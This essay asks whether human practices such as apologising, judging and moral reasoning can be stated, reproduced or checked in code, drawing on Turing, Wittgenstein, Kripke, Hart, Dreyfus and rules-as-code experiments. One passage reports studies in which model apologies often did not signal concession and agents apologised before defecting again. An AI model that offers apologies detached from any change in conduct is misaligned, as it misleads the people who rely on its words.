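# Can Human Practice Be Written as Code, and Can Models Learn It from Human Work?

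## Tasks with one right answer and human practices

Whether a computer program can do what people do by judgement is one of the oldest questions in the philosophy of artificial intelligence. A program consists of instructions, but nobody has a complete set of instructions for how a judge passes sentence or how a friend decides whether to forgive. For decades the question was debated mostly by philosophers and by researchers who tried to write expert knowledge down as rules. It became practical once companies trained models on very large amounts of human writing and ratings, and people began asking those models for advice, marks on essays and opinions on poems.

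### A sorted list and a good apology

One simple way to sort the numbers 7, 3, 5 into ascending order is to take them one at a time and insert each into its place among those already sorted. The sorted list starts with 7, then 3 goes before it, and 5 goes between them. A programmer can write this method in a few lines, and it works on any list of numbers. Checking the result is just as easy. Each number must be at least as large as the one before it, and the result must contain exactly the numbers in the original list, so 3, 5, 5 fails although it is in order.

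The check matters more than the method. A joke algorithm shuffles the list at random, runs the check, and shuffles again if the list fails. With ten items this takes tens of millions of steps on average, but the list that finally passes is as correct as any other. Everything anyone means by "sorted" is in the check. Sorting is therefore a *single-answer task*, one for which a fixed procedure decides whether any given result is correct. (The name is a little loose, since two quite different pieces of software can both pass the same test. What counts is that the verdict never depends on who runs the check.)

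The philosopher Nick Smith lists twelve features of the weightiest kind of apology, which he calls a categorical apology. They include setting out the facts, accepting responsibility, identifying the moral principle behind the wrong, treating the victim as a moral agent, committing to reform and having the appropriate feelings. Smith treats the list as an ideal against which to measure real apologies. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) warns against using it as a definition, because a legitimate apology may lack some of the features, perhaps even all of them. A checker also couldn't verify some of the features when the apology is made. The words don't show whether the apologiser feels guilt, and a commitment to reform can be judged only by what the apologiser does afterwards, so a victim can reasonably accept an apology and later think it worthless.

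People also disagree about the same apology. Bonensteffen, Zebel and Giebels (2020), in *Sincerity Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, asked 58 students to imagine themselves the victim of a crime and showed them a video of the offender, played by an actor, apologising with remorse. They chose this recording because viewers in an earlier study had differed substantially over how sincere it was. The sincerity the students expected beforehand and their attitude to programmes for resocialising offenders both predicted how sincere they judged the apology to be. The longer students looked at the offender's eyes and eyebrows, the more convinced they were that he took responsibility if they favoured such programmes, and the less convinced if they disliked them. This last result comes from an exploratory analysis of a small sample and may not hold up, but if it does, closer attention to the same evidence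 increased disagreement.

These students may have disagreed about whether the man was sorry, which has one right answer even if nobody can see it. But whether an apology is good enough also depends on how much an apology should count for, and standards for that seem to vary. *Socio-Ecological Hypothesis of Reconciliation* compared how willing Japanese and American participants were to remain friends with an offender who had offered an apology, compensation, both or neither. It predicted that apology would have more effect in Japan and compensation more in the United States. The joint effect of the two did differ by country, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not by itself establish the predicted direction.

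Judging an apology belongs to a *practice*, a shared human activity whose standards people learn by taking part and can revise. Judging in court, teaching and writing poetry are other practices. In *AI working within norms, AI working on norms*, the blogger andreiski argues that some views in a practice are better supported than others, and that a model can do more than record who holds which opinion. The post compares two defences of free will. One rests only on the feeling of being the author of one's actions. The other distinguishes freedom from compulsion, which people care about, from freedom from physical causes, which they may not need. Both reach the same conclusion and the second is plainly the better argument, so readers must have a standard for judging arguments even when they have none for judging the conclusion. Standards can also change for reasons. Feminist critics showed how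 the literary canon had excluded women writers, and syllabuses changed as a result, which is hard to describe as just a shift in taste.

A single subject can also contain both kinds of question. In mathematics, there is one right answer to whether a formal proof follows from its axioms, but not to whether the theorem was worth proving. For centuries mathematicians tried to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms. In andreiski's retelling, progress came when Bolyai and Lobachevsky took seriously a geometry in which the postulate is false. Checking proofs could not have shown them that they should do this. Even sorting requires some judgment, because someone has to decide whether van Gogh goes under V or G before the program can run.

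*Judgement* is the ability to decide a case well when no stated rule settles it. A practice is *codifiable* if someone could state it in full as rules that any person or machine could apply without judgement.

### Turing's argument from informality of behaviour

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) called one objection to the idea of a thinking machine the argument from informality of behaviour. It holds that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. In his example, a driver who stops on red and goes on green meets a faulty traffic light that shows both at once. Stopping is perhaps safest, but doing so may cause some further difficulty later. Turing agrees that it appears impossible to write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for those that arise from traffic lights.

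Turing objects to the next step. As he reconstructs the argument, a man with a definite set of rules for his whole life would be no better than a machine; there are no such rules; so men cannot be machines. The conclusion does not follow, because living by a complete set of rules would be one way to be a machine, and the argument does not rule out others. In the same way, an animal that is not a spaniel may still be a dog. Turing calls the fault an undistributed middle, though a modern textbook would more likely call it denying the antecedent.

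Turing suspects that the argument sounds better than it is because it confuses two kinds of rules. *Rules of conduct* are precepts that a person can be conscious of and act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights". *Laws of behaviour* are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". The argument is valid if it refers to laws of behaviour, since a machine must be subject to them and people who were subject to none would not be machines. But the premise that people are subject to none is then unsupported. It is easy to see that rules of conduct don't cover every situation, but laws of behaviour can only be found by observation, and no amount of observation could show that there are none left to find.

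To illustrate this, Turing describes a small program he had written for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, the machine returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the output for an untried number. The machine followed a complete set of laws, but an observer could have watched it for years without finding them.

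The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* makes the same point by distinguishing what people will do from what they ought to do. If the world is deterministic, laws fix what both people and machines will do, though perhaps nobody can write them down. If it is not, such laws need not exist for either, since a machine can take input from a random physical process. Nobody has given a reason why complete rules about what one ought to do should exist for machines but not for people. The argument gets its force by comparing what people ought to do with what machines will do.

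Turing's reply rebuts an argument that machines cannot behave as people do, but it gives no method for building a machine that does. The Manchester program also gives a reason for doubt. If observation cannot recover the laws behind a program that uses 1,000 units of storage, it may not recover those behind a good judge's decisions. Later critics took up this doubt, among them Hubert Dreyfus, who held that expertise rests on intuition that formal rules will not capture. His arguments owe something to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule.

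### Stating, reproducing and checking

Turing concedes that nobody can write down all the rules of conduct, but denies that this stops a machine from behaving as people do. "Captured in code" therefore has at least three meanings. *Stating* a practice means writing it out as explicit rules, *reproducing* it means building a program that behaves as practitioners do, and *checking* it means building a program that scores results. A few lines of code can do all three for sorting, but for human practices, doing one does not guarantee the others.

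In logic, stating all the rules is not enough to reproduce good reasoning. A logician can write out every permitted step of a formal system, but at each point the rules permit a very large number of steps. Turing observes that the choice among them makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", though both are perfectly sound. A program that holds only the rules may therefore reason badly. Similarly, a script and a trigger fully specify the recorded message that apologises to callers for the delay, but the resulting apology has two or three of Smith's twelve features and almost no weight.

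Code can check mathematical proofs, even though nobody can write down rules for finding the ones that mathematicians will care about. A proof assistant, a program that verifies formal proofs step by step, can accept or reject any proof in the right format.

Chatbot apologies, which no one scripts, are the clearest case of reproducing a practice without stating it. Ashktorab and colleagues note that a chatbot may vary the wording of its apologies and include details of the conversation, a skill they attribute to training on human text. Some philosophers object that an apology requires beliefs and intentions, which a chatbot arguably lacks, so its output is at best a quasi-apology. But a chatbot reproduces the practice, in the sense used here, if its words would count as an apology when a person said them sincerely.

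A model that writes an apology may not follow the rest of the practice. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined what models wrote after a user disputed one of their claims. Of the replies that contained an apology, 58.7% still maintained the claim, compared with 68.1% of the replies without one. Maintaining a claim is right when the claim is true, so these figures don't measure how many apologies were bad, but they do mean that "I'm sorry" is a poor guide to whether the model has conceded. *From Apology to Action* (2026) had model agents apologise to each other after rounds of a strategic game. Some of the apologies came before cooperation, and others came before further rounds in which both sides defected.

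These results also make apologies harder to check. A program that looked for regret and acceptance of responsibility in the wording would pass apologies that led nowhere. People have the same difficulty, since apologies are easy to fake, and *Sorries seem to have the harder words* cites evidence that they seem more sincere when the apologiser gives something up, for instance by paying compensation. A program can check whether a payment or a cooperative move followed, but that is only one thing people want from an apology. A developer who treats it as the whole has replaced the practice with a single-answer task. Differences in what audiences prefer also complicate checking. Ashktorab and colleagues asked 162 people to choose between pairs of chatbot apologies. People generally preferred the kind that explained how the error came about, but after a biased answer they favoured one that acknowledged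 the hurt, and after an invented citation they showed no clear preference. A score based on the overall preference would have been wrong for the biased answer.

A trained neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, is code but not a rulebook. It consists of a great many numbers and a fairly short program that multiplies and adds them. Someone with enough paper could do the arithmetic by hand and produce the same apology as the network, so in a limited sense the network is a complete set of rules. But these rules are laws of behaviour, which describe how the network behaves. Stating a practice requires rules of conduct, which people can follow, teach or dispute, and a network can work without them. It contains no instruction to accept responsibility before offering an excuse, and a person who did the arithmetic would learn no such rule about apologising.

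### How a model learns from human material

Turing estimated that sixty people might take about fifty years to write such a program by hand, if each matched his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day and no work had to be discarded. He proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it instead. He expected that the teacher would "often be very largely ignorant" of what went on inside the machine, which is largely true of the people who train models now.

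A *language model* is a network that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. To write, a program picks one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

*Pretraining* sets the numbers in the network. The training program takes a passage, usually written by a person, has the model predict the next piece, and compares the prediction with what the writer wrote. If the model gave the true next piece a probability $p$, the penalty is $-\ln p$, which is about 0.7 when $p$ is one half and about 4.6 when $p$ is one in a hundred. The program then adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this across an enormous amount of text. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the passage was wise, so a graceful apology and a shabby one both count as correct because somebody wrote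 them.

*Fine-tuning* on examples continues the same process with a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts, typically questions paired with the kind of answers the developer wants. Choosing these examples is the first point at which someone deliberately applies their own standards to the training.

In *reinforcement learning*, by contrast, the model writes its own answer, the answer receives a score, called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model's numbers so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The method resembles the shuffling algorithm, except that the model's guesses improve as it goes. Turing described the principle in terms of rewards and punishments. He pointed out that if a pupil learns only through these, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. In his example, a child who had to discover the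 poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. He concluded that the teacher needs another channel as well. In current models, pretraining provides that channel, so reinforcement learning starts from a network that can already write.

In reinforcement learning, a task with one right answer can use a *verifiable reward*, which a program computes from a known answer or a software test. No such program exists for a human practice, so developers often use a *reward model*, a second network that learns from human comparisons of answers to score any answer. Reinforcement learning therefore requires a practice to be checkable, whereas pretraining and fine-tuning on examples aim only to reproduce it.

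A model trained on material of this kind might acquire judgement, or it might pick up only the wording in which people express theirs. The material might also limit what the model can do. This second worry is older than electronic computers. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing answered that nobody can be certain his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". In pretraining, the limit is that a model that predicted human text perfectly would make people's mistakes as often as people make them. Reinforcement learning makes a model less dependent on human text, because a reward can go to an answer that no person has ever written. For an apology or a prison sentence, though, the reward depends on human verdicts, and the people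 who give them disagree.

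## Why a rule does not settle how it is applied

People who disagree about an apology or a prison sentence can try to write down their standard, and add more detail when that fails. Several twentieth-century philosophers argued that nobody could ever finish writing such a standard. They gave at least five arguments with different premises, though writers on AI often treat them as one. The best known argument, if it is sound, applies to the rules of addition as well as to standards for apologies.

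### The pupil who adds two

In Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher trains a pupil to continue number series and tests him on numbers up to 1000. The teacher then asks him to go on adding 2 past 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he went on in the same way. Going over the old examples does not help, because they fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000".

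The teacher can protest that he meant 1002 to follow 1000. Wittgenstein accepts this, but points out that the teacher had probably not thought of that step, and certainly not of every other step, such as 1868 after 1866. The teacher can truthfully claim only that he would have said "1002" if asked. He could add an instruction, such as "always write the next number but one", but the pupil may apply that oddly too.

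The American philosopher Saul Kripke made a sharper puzzle of this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, since a life has room for only so many sums.) Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, a function that Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes as

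$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if both } x \text{ and } y \text{ are less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every sum she has ever done fits quus as well as plus, so if she wants to use the word "plus" as she did before, perhaps she should say 5. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is mad, but he asks what fact about her makes it false.

She might reply that she learned a rule: to add two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The sceptic answers that by "count" she meant *quount*, which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 whenever one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles.

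1. Any finite set of examples or past uses fits several rules, which disagree about some new case.
2. Someone who wants to single out one of these rules can state a further rule for applying it.
3. The words of the further rule also have only a finite history of use, so premise 1 holds for them too.
4. Therefore no stock of stated rules, however large, settles by itself what to do in the new case.

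Kripke's sceptic claims that no other fact settles what someone means by "plus" either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists the facts Kripke rejects, including the simplicity of the addition hypothesis, a special experience of meaning plus, and a disposition to give the sum. The appeal to a disposition fails for two reasons. People have no disposition to add numbers too long to take in, so the sceptic can redefine quus, the rival to plus, to differ from it only for those numbers. A disposition also concerns what someone will answer, whereas what they mean by "plus" has to bear on what they should answer.

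Kripke also rejects the idea that a machine could embody addition, which is the answer that matters most for code, because a real machine is finite and can break. Wittgenstein had remarked that people talk as if a machine already contained all its future movements, forgetting that its parts may bend or melt. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor made small errors in some divisions. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, it gave about 1.3337 instead of 1.3338. If the chip's behaviour had defined division, this result could not have been an error. Someone still has to judge whether what a machine does when it runs a program is correct.

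Kripke calls the sceptic's conclusion "insane and intolerable". He takes from Wittgenstein the solution that an answer counts as correct if it agrees with the one the community would give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that he presented all this as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", and many scholars think Wittgenstein held no such view. *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game* (Child 2024) argues that, for Wittgenstein, a rule can guide people without first being interpreted, so the regress never starts. On this reading, a signpost guides walkers because they have learned to react to signposts in a certain way and there is a regular custom of using them. Child is responding to Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, who read the same passages as giving up the idea that rules determine meaning at all.

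Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, also rejects the sceptical reading. He points out that people must follow some basic rules without a definition, because otherwise the definitions would never end. Most people can recognise a tool or a game but could not define either. Pettit traces this ability to three things humans do anyway. They become sensitive to patterns, they act together, and they teach one another, which leads them to assume that when two people classify a thing differently, at least one is wrong. These philosophers disagree on much, but they all hold that a person gets from the rule to the act by something other than a further rule.

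### What makes addition different

The regress applies to both single-answer tasks and practices, so it cannot distinguish them. Nor does it prove that a task cannot be stated as rules, since it applies to addition and programmers write rules for addition every day. They can do this because applying a rule like "carry the one" takes schooling, or a working chip, but no judgement.

Wittgenstein's remarks suggest that without agreement on how to apply its rules, arithmetic would be closer to an art. He observes that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether someone has obeyed a rule. He also imagines children who each calculate in their own way by listening to an inner voice, and says that this would be like composing.

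The existence of a check is another candidate, but a check is itself a rule that somebody has to apply. The check for sorted lists depends on agreement: it works because nobody disputes that 7 is larger than 5. Agreement about the final verdict is not quite enough, though. Nearly everyone would call the recorded apology to callers a poor apology, yet no procedure produces that verdict. People can also disagree about the answer to a long multiplication, even though there is a procedure for working it out.

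Two people who disagree about a multiplication can go through it line by line until they find where they differ, and then one of them will see the slip. People who disagree about an apology can also break the question into smaller ones, such as whether the person apologizing accepted responsibility and whether "I'm sorry you were hurt" counts as accepting it, but these are no easier to agree on. A task with a single answer therefore seems to need near-universal agreement about small steps, and a way to get from those steps to the answer. So the difference between such tasks and others is partly one of degree, and it depends on how people have learned to apply their words as well as on the task.

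### Vehicles in the park

Friedrich Waismann, who had worked closely with Wittgenstein in Vienna, asked in his paper "Verifiability" (1945) whether a cat that grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, would still be a cat. Past use of the word does not decide this. He used the term *open texture* to describe how the meaning of a general term leaves its application to unforeseen cases unsettled. Open texture differs from vagueness. People can make "heap" less vague by setting a minimum number of grains, but no definition of "cat" covers everything that might happen.

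The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law. A rule that forbids vehicles in the park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart argues in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and so have not settled what they want in the cases they did not foresee. The makers of the park rule wanted peace and quiet, but had not considered how much of it they would give up so that children could enjoy toy cars. When such a case arises, someone has to make that choice because the rule does not settle it.

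Hart thought that this affected only the edges of a rule, and that most cases fall in its settled core. His critic Lon Fuller replied in 1958 with the case of local patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule forbids this one. If Fuller is right, a program can't even sort the easy cases from the hard ones by looking up the word "vehicle". Child quotes Wittgenstein making a similar point about calculation. A rule that said when a mistake was impossible would have to contain the words "in normal circumstances", and people can recognise normal circumstances but cannot describe them exactly.

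Rules also leave things out. Seo and Thorson's *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* retells a story by the playwright Jean Kerr, who was giving a dinner party and told her three sons to keep out of the living room, leave the guest towels alone and not put their bicycles on the front steps. The boys ate the daisies on the table. This broke none of her rules, though she could reasonably have expected them to understand what the rules were for.

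Rule-makers can respond by stipulating a definition. A city could define a vehicle as anything with a registration plate, and a camera at the gate could then enforce the rule. This turns the question into a single-answer task, and people who write statutes as programs have to do something like it. But the definition also applies to cases nobody has considered, and some of the results are bad, such as admitting an unregistered racing car and keeping out an ambulance. A sorting program avoids this problem because it can refuse any input that is not a number, whereas a court has to decide the case in front of it. Even in mathematics this protection is incomplete. *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment* (Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya, 2024) cites recent work on open texture in mathematical concepts.

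Open texture is a weaker claim than the regress, and a more useful one. It applies only to some cases, and it distinguishes terms like "vehicle" from procedures like column addition. It also allows for a practice that can be codified nine times out of ten.

### Kindness, fairness and moral principles

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) uses Wittgenstein's example of the pupil to attack the assumption that if a kind or fair person acts consistently, there must be a principle behind it that someone could state. He argues that even in arithmetic, our confidence that other people will go on as we do rests on shared training and responses, not on an underlying rule that forces them to. So the lack of a formula for kindness doesn't show that kind people act at random. He thinks anyone who tries to write such a formula will meet cases where applying it mechanically strikes them as wrong, even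 though they haven't changed their mind about kindness. He concludes that what a virtuous person knows can't be codified.

The appeal to Wittgenstein removes an objection, but it can't establish the conclusion, since addition rests on the same foundations and people can codify addition. The conclusion therefore depends on the last premise, about the cases that keep turning up. That premise is a plausible description of what has happened to moral codes so far, but not a proof about all possible ones.

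McDowell also argues from hard cases, and the lecture handout *Virtue and reason III* (2019) presents this argument as a dilemma. In a hard case, reasons run out and one person can only tell the other, "You just don't see it." If moral judgement consisted in deducing answers from principles, the case would have an answer that the two were not clever enough to find, and it would not really be hard. If it really is hard, moral judgement does not consist in such deduction. But a question can be very hard and still have a deductive answer, as with theorems that follow from their axioms but took mathematicians centuries to prove. The argument therefore needs cases in which both people know all the facts, make no mistakes and still disagree. Such cases do seem to exist, but a defender of principles may say that they have no right answer, perhaps because several basic values conflict and have no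 common measure.

Jonathan Dancy's *particularism* holds that any consideration that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count for nothing, or against it, in another. His example in *Moral Reasons* (1993) is a borrowed book. That I borrowed it from you is normally a reason to return it to you. But if I find out that you stole it from the library, I have no reason at all to return it to you, not even one that the library's claim outweighs. A moral principle is a claim that some feature always counts the same way. If no feature does, no such principle is true, and we have to make moral judgements without them.

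Defenders of principles have several answers. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that a principle can include the conditions under which a reason counts, as in "return what you borrowed from its rightful owner". Dancy can look for an exception to the amended principle, but the two sides disagree about whether he will always find one. Others defend weaker principles that state only what counts for or against an act, as W. D. Ross did in 1930. On this view, breaking a promise always counts against an act, even if something else counts for more. Brad Hooker adds the practical concern that people need to be able to predict one another, and it is hard to trust somebody who may conclude that a promise counts for nothing in a particular case.

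Ross's kind of principle may well survive particularism. But a list of considerations without a rule for weighing them leaves the decision to judgement, so a practice with such principles would still not be codifiable.

For the study of machine learning, the most interesting reply is "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000), by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith. They argue that children learn to use words like "fair" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases in ways that other people recognise as correct. If fair acts had nothing in common that a learner could pick up, this ability would be inexplicable, so there must be a pattern. Particularists can accept that there is a pattern and still deny that anyone could write it down in a usable form, but then they have conceded that finite creatures learn it from examples.

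### Bicycles, chess and expert systems

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people can know more than they can tell. For example, they can recognise a face among thousands but can't say how. His earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) uses the example of balancing on a bicycle, which he thought few cyclists could explain. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into the fall, following a curve. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Most cyclists do this without knowing the formula, and learning it won't keep a beginner upright. Polanyi concludes that the rules of an art can help someone who already has the skill, but can't replace that skill.

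But somebody has stated the rule for riding a bicycle. A person can't compute the curve fast enough to use the rule, but a machine with a motor and a sensor can, and engineers have built robots that ride bicycles. The example therefore shows that knowledge can be tacit in people and still be codifiable. To conclude that a skill can't be stated as a rule, one needs a reason why nobody could discover its formula, and practitioners' inability to recite the formula isn't such a reason.

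In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart set out a more detailed account of skill, which Hubert used to attack the AI of his day. Beginners, they say, follow rules about features that anyone can pick out, such as "change gear at ten miles an hour". With experience, drivers start to listen to the engine, and experts see what a situation calls for because it resembles others they have met. When asked for their rules, experts fall back on the ones they learned as beginners. Companies in the 1980s were building *expert systems*, programs made from rules that engineers collected by interviewing experts. On the Dreyfus account, such a program would never be as good as the people interviewed. As evidence that experts don't rely on rules, the brothers had the chess master Julio Kaplan add up numbers read out at about one a second while he played fast chess against a slightly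 weaker master. He more than held his own. This was one player on one occasion, but it is hard to see how he could have been working through rules while adding.

Dreyfus also described a regress. A practical rule holds only if other things are equal, and saying when they are equal takes another rule with the same condition. He thought that a background of bodily habits, needs and culture stops this regress in people, and that nobody could write that background down as a set of facts.

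Chess was an awkward example for Dreyfus. In the 1960s he remarked that no program yet played a decent game, and then lost to one. Later programs beat the world champion by searching enormous numbers of positions, which no human expert does. Dreyfus answered that chess is a domain cut off from the rest of life. That may be a fair reply, but the result shows that a rule-based program can outplay experts even if they don't use rules. Pettit's account suggests another qualification. He compares habit to a herd that a cowboy lets wander while watching for strays. An expert who consults no rule may still be ready to stop and think when something looks wrong, and Pettit counts this readiness as a way of following a rule.

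Dreyfus was more favourable to neural networks. By 1992 he accepted that they could capture some of the tendencies and attitudes he considered essential to expertise, and in 2007 he said that he had won the argument over rule-based AI. But he still doubted that networks would generalise as people do. He liked to tell of an army project in which a network learned to distinguish photographs of a forest with tanks from photographs without them, but failed on new pictures. The photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Nobody seems to have traced the original experiment, and it may be a legend. Still, it illustrates how the quus problem could arise in engineering, because the examples fit two rules and the network learned the wrong one. Dreyfus thought that a network might have to resemble a human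 brain, and perhaps have human needs and a human body, before it would find the same things similar as people do. He died in 2017, and his argument hardly considers the possibility that language models could get some of the background second-hand, from training text that records what creatures with bodies and needs find similar.

### Actions that depend on the setting

The sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch tried to specify which human actions machines can take over. In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), they call an action *mimeomorphic* if people try to perform it with the same behaviour every time, or don't care about the variations. Saluting and swinging a golf club are examples. *Polimorphic* actions require different behaviour in different settings, and only someone who understands the society can tell which behaviour fits. Greeting a friend and writing a love letter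 are polimorphic. Repeating the same words to a friend in the same tone every few minutes would soon stop counting as a greeting, and a copy of last year's love letter would not work as a new one.

They argue that a machine can replace people in mimeomorphic actions by copying the behaviour, because there is nothing else to copy. Polimorphic actions have no fixed behaviour, so a machine would need to understand the setting, which they think only members of a society learn to do. In Polanyi's example of the cyclist, a machine can balance by formula, but riding through traffic is polimorphic because the cyclist has to judge whether a driver's wave means "after you" or "get out of the way".

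This distinction separates arithmetic from apology better than the regress does. An apology that ignored what had happened would be a bad one, and the recorded message to callers is mimeomorphic because it does ignore it. But the claim that only members of a society can perform actions with no fixed behaviour looks weaker than it did in 1998, because chatbots already fit their apologies to the conversation without having grown up in a society. Collins and Kusch can reply that the models rely on text from people who did, and will fall behind as customs change. That is a reason to expect mistakes about new customs, but it doesn't show that the models fail at what was already in the text they learned from.

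### What this means for a model trained on examples

Nearly everything in these five arguments concerns stating a practice rather than learning one. Wittgenstein's teacher can't put the whole of "add 2" into words, but pupils still learn it. McDowell's kind person has no formula, and learned kindness by being brought up among people who showed it. Dreyfus's experts acquired their skill from thousands of cases. In each example, a learner becomes competent from a limited number of cases without a complete set of rules, which is also what trainers ask of a neural network. None of these arguments shows that only humans can learn this way. Dreyfus, and Collins and Kusch, come closest to claiming it, but they rely on further premises about bodies and societies.

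The arguments do raise a problem for *checking*. A program that scores apologies has to contain either stated criteria or a trained model. The criteria will be applied to cases that the people who wrote them did not foresee, and the model may have learned to detect something that only happened to accompany good apologies in its training examples.

Open texture also limits *reproducing*, and better training would not remove this limit. When a case is so new that practitioners have not decided what to say about it, a model will still produce an answer, but there is no behaviour yet for that answer to match.

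### Whether a language model follows rules

Several writers have used Wittgenstein to argue that a language model does not follow rules even when its output is right. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine can produce results that fit the rule of addition without following it, because following a rule means belonging to a practice in which other people can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. For example, in *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines two people whose yells and foot-stamping can be translated into the moves of a correct game of chess. He asks what right anyone would have to say that they were playing a game.

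Seo and Thorson similarly distinguish behaviour that a rule merely governs from behaviour that follows a rule. Someone following a rule can make a mistake, as when a diner gets the tip wrong, but a falling rock can't make a mistake about gravity. They hold that programmers can write any rule, including a moral one, as a procedure with blanks for the details of the situation. But knowing whether the program follows the intended rule depends on a community's continuing judgment, and people may disagree about which community to ask on moral questions.

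Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the quus argument to how researchers test models. A model's training data are a finite history of use, so they fit many rules. A test on unfamiliar examples adds only a few more cases. The paper illustrates this with addition. Models were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers, though the rule for adding had not changed. Barman and colleagues also tried six remedies from earlier research. With many of them, the collapse came only at longer numbers, but none prevented it. They argue that a system which had learned the rule would get worse gradually, through slips and limits of memory.

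The collapse is good evidence that these models had learned something narrower than addition, though it is weaker evidence about a chatbot that can pass a long sum to a calculator. This evidence doesn't depend on Kripke's argument. His sceptic would still doubt that a model was following the rule if it added correctly at every length anyone tried, and he has the same doubts about people. So if the quus argument showed that models have no rule, it would show that nobody has one. Barman and colleagues are aware of this, and note that Kripke's own solution treats speakers and models differently. Other people in an ongoing practice hold a speaker to the rule, while a model under test is checked only against a benchmark, which is an unchanging record of judgements about fixed cases.

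Other readers take Wittgenstein to care about performance. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya cite several, including one who speaks of "understanding-as-performance" and Rom Harré, who sees a partial overlap with Turing's test. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya leave aside whether machines think. They agree with the critics that machines follow rules mechanically while people adapt them to the circumstances, but they see people as misaligned with one another too, and aligned only through shared training and a shared life. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) holds that rules are models of regularities in behaviour, not its source. If so, a network's lack of an internal rulebook is no objection to it, since people don't have one either.

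Much of the disagreement is about what counts as correction. Wittgenstein describes a teacher who guides a pupil by "expressions of agreement, rejection, expectation, encouragement", which also roughly describes training a model on human ratings. So models are partly inside practices of correction. But they mostly receive correction rather than give it, and the weights of most deployed models stay fixed between rounds of training. People in a practice also correct their teachers now and then, and sometimes the practice changes as a result. There may be no sharp answer to whether a learner that only receives correction "follows" a rule. Wittgenstein asks whether calculating prodigies who get the right answer but can't say how should count as calculating, and replies only that this is a family of cases.

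Who or what applies the rule hardly matters for addition, because anyone can check the answer. It matters more when a case is new. Suppose a judge decides that an electric scooter is a vehicle. The judge has to give reasons, the losing side can appeal, and later courts can cite the ruling or refuse to follow it. A model can produce the same ruling with the same reasons, or perhaps better ones, but this doesn't settle whether a scooter is a vehicle until someone with the authority to decide adopts the ruling.

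## What happened when human rules were written as programs

Law has the most explicit rules of any practice, so if people can write any practice as code, they should be able to write law that way. Few of those who have tried expected to encode everything a judge does. They usually hold that a program can model an area of law to the extent that officials have little room to reach different results in it, a view the legal scholar Harry Surden calls the *variable determinacy thesis*. Income tax is therefore a good candidate, unlike deciding how much blame a defendant deserves. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports a similar view among Australian commentators, who think that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code.

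On this view, a speed limit should be about as easy as law gets.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In an experiment reported in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and prepared a second dataset with the speed limits along the route. Then 52 programmers, each working alone, wrote programs to count the violations and issue mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the car was a Toyota Prius, and the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point, who had two weeks for the task. One group had to implement "the letter of the law". Another worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

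Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programmers all had the same data, but their programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) later said in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that a typical driver could have received over 500 tickets for that one hour. On an ordinary day, the same road had at most two police cars, and often none.

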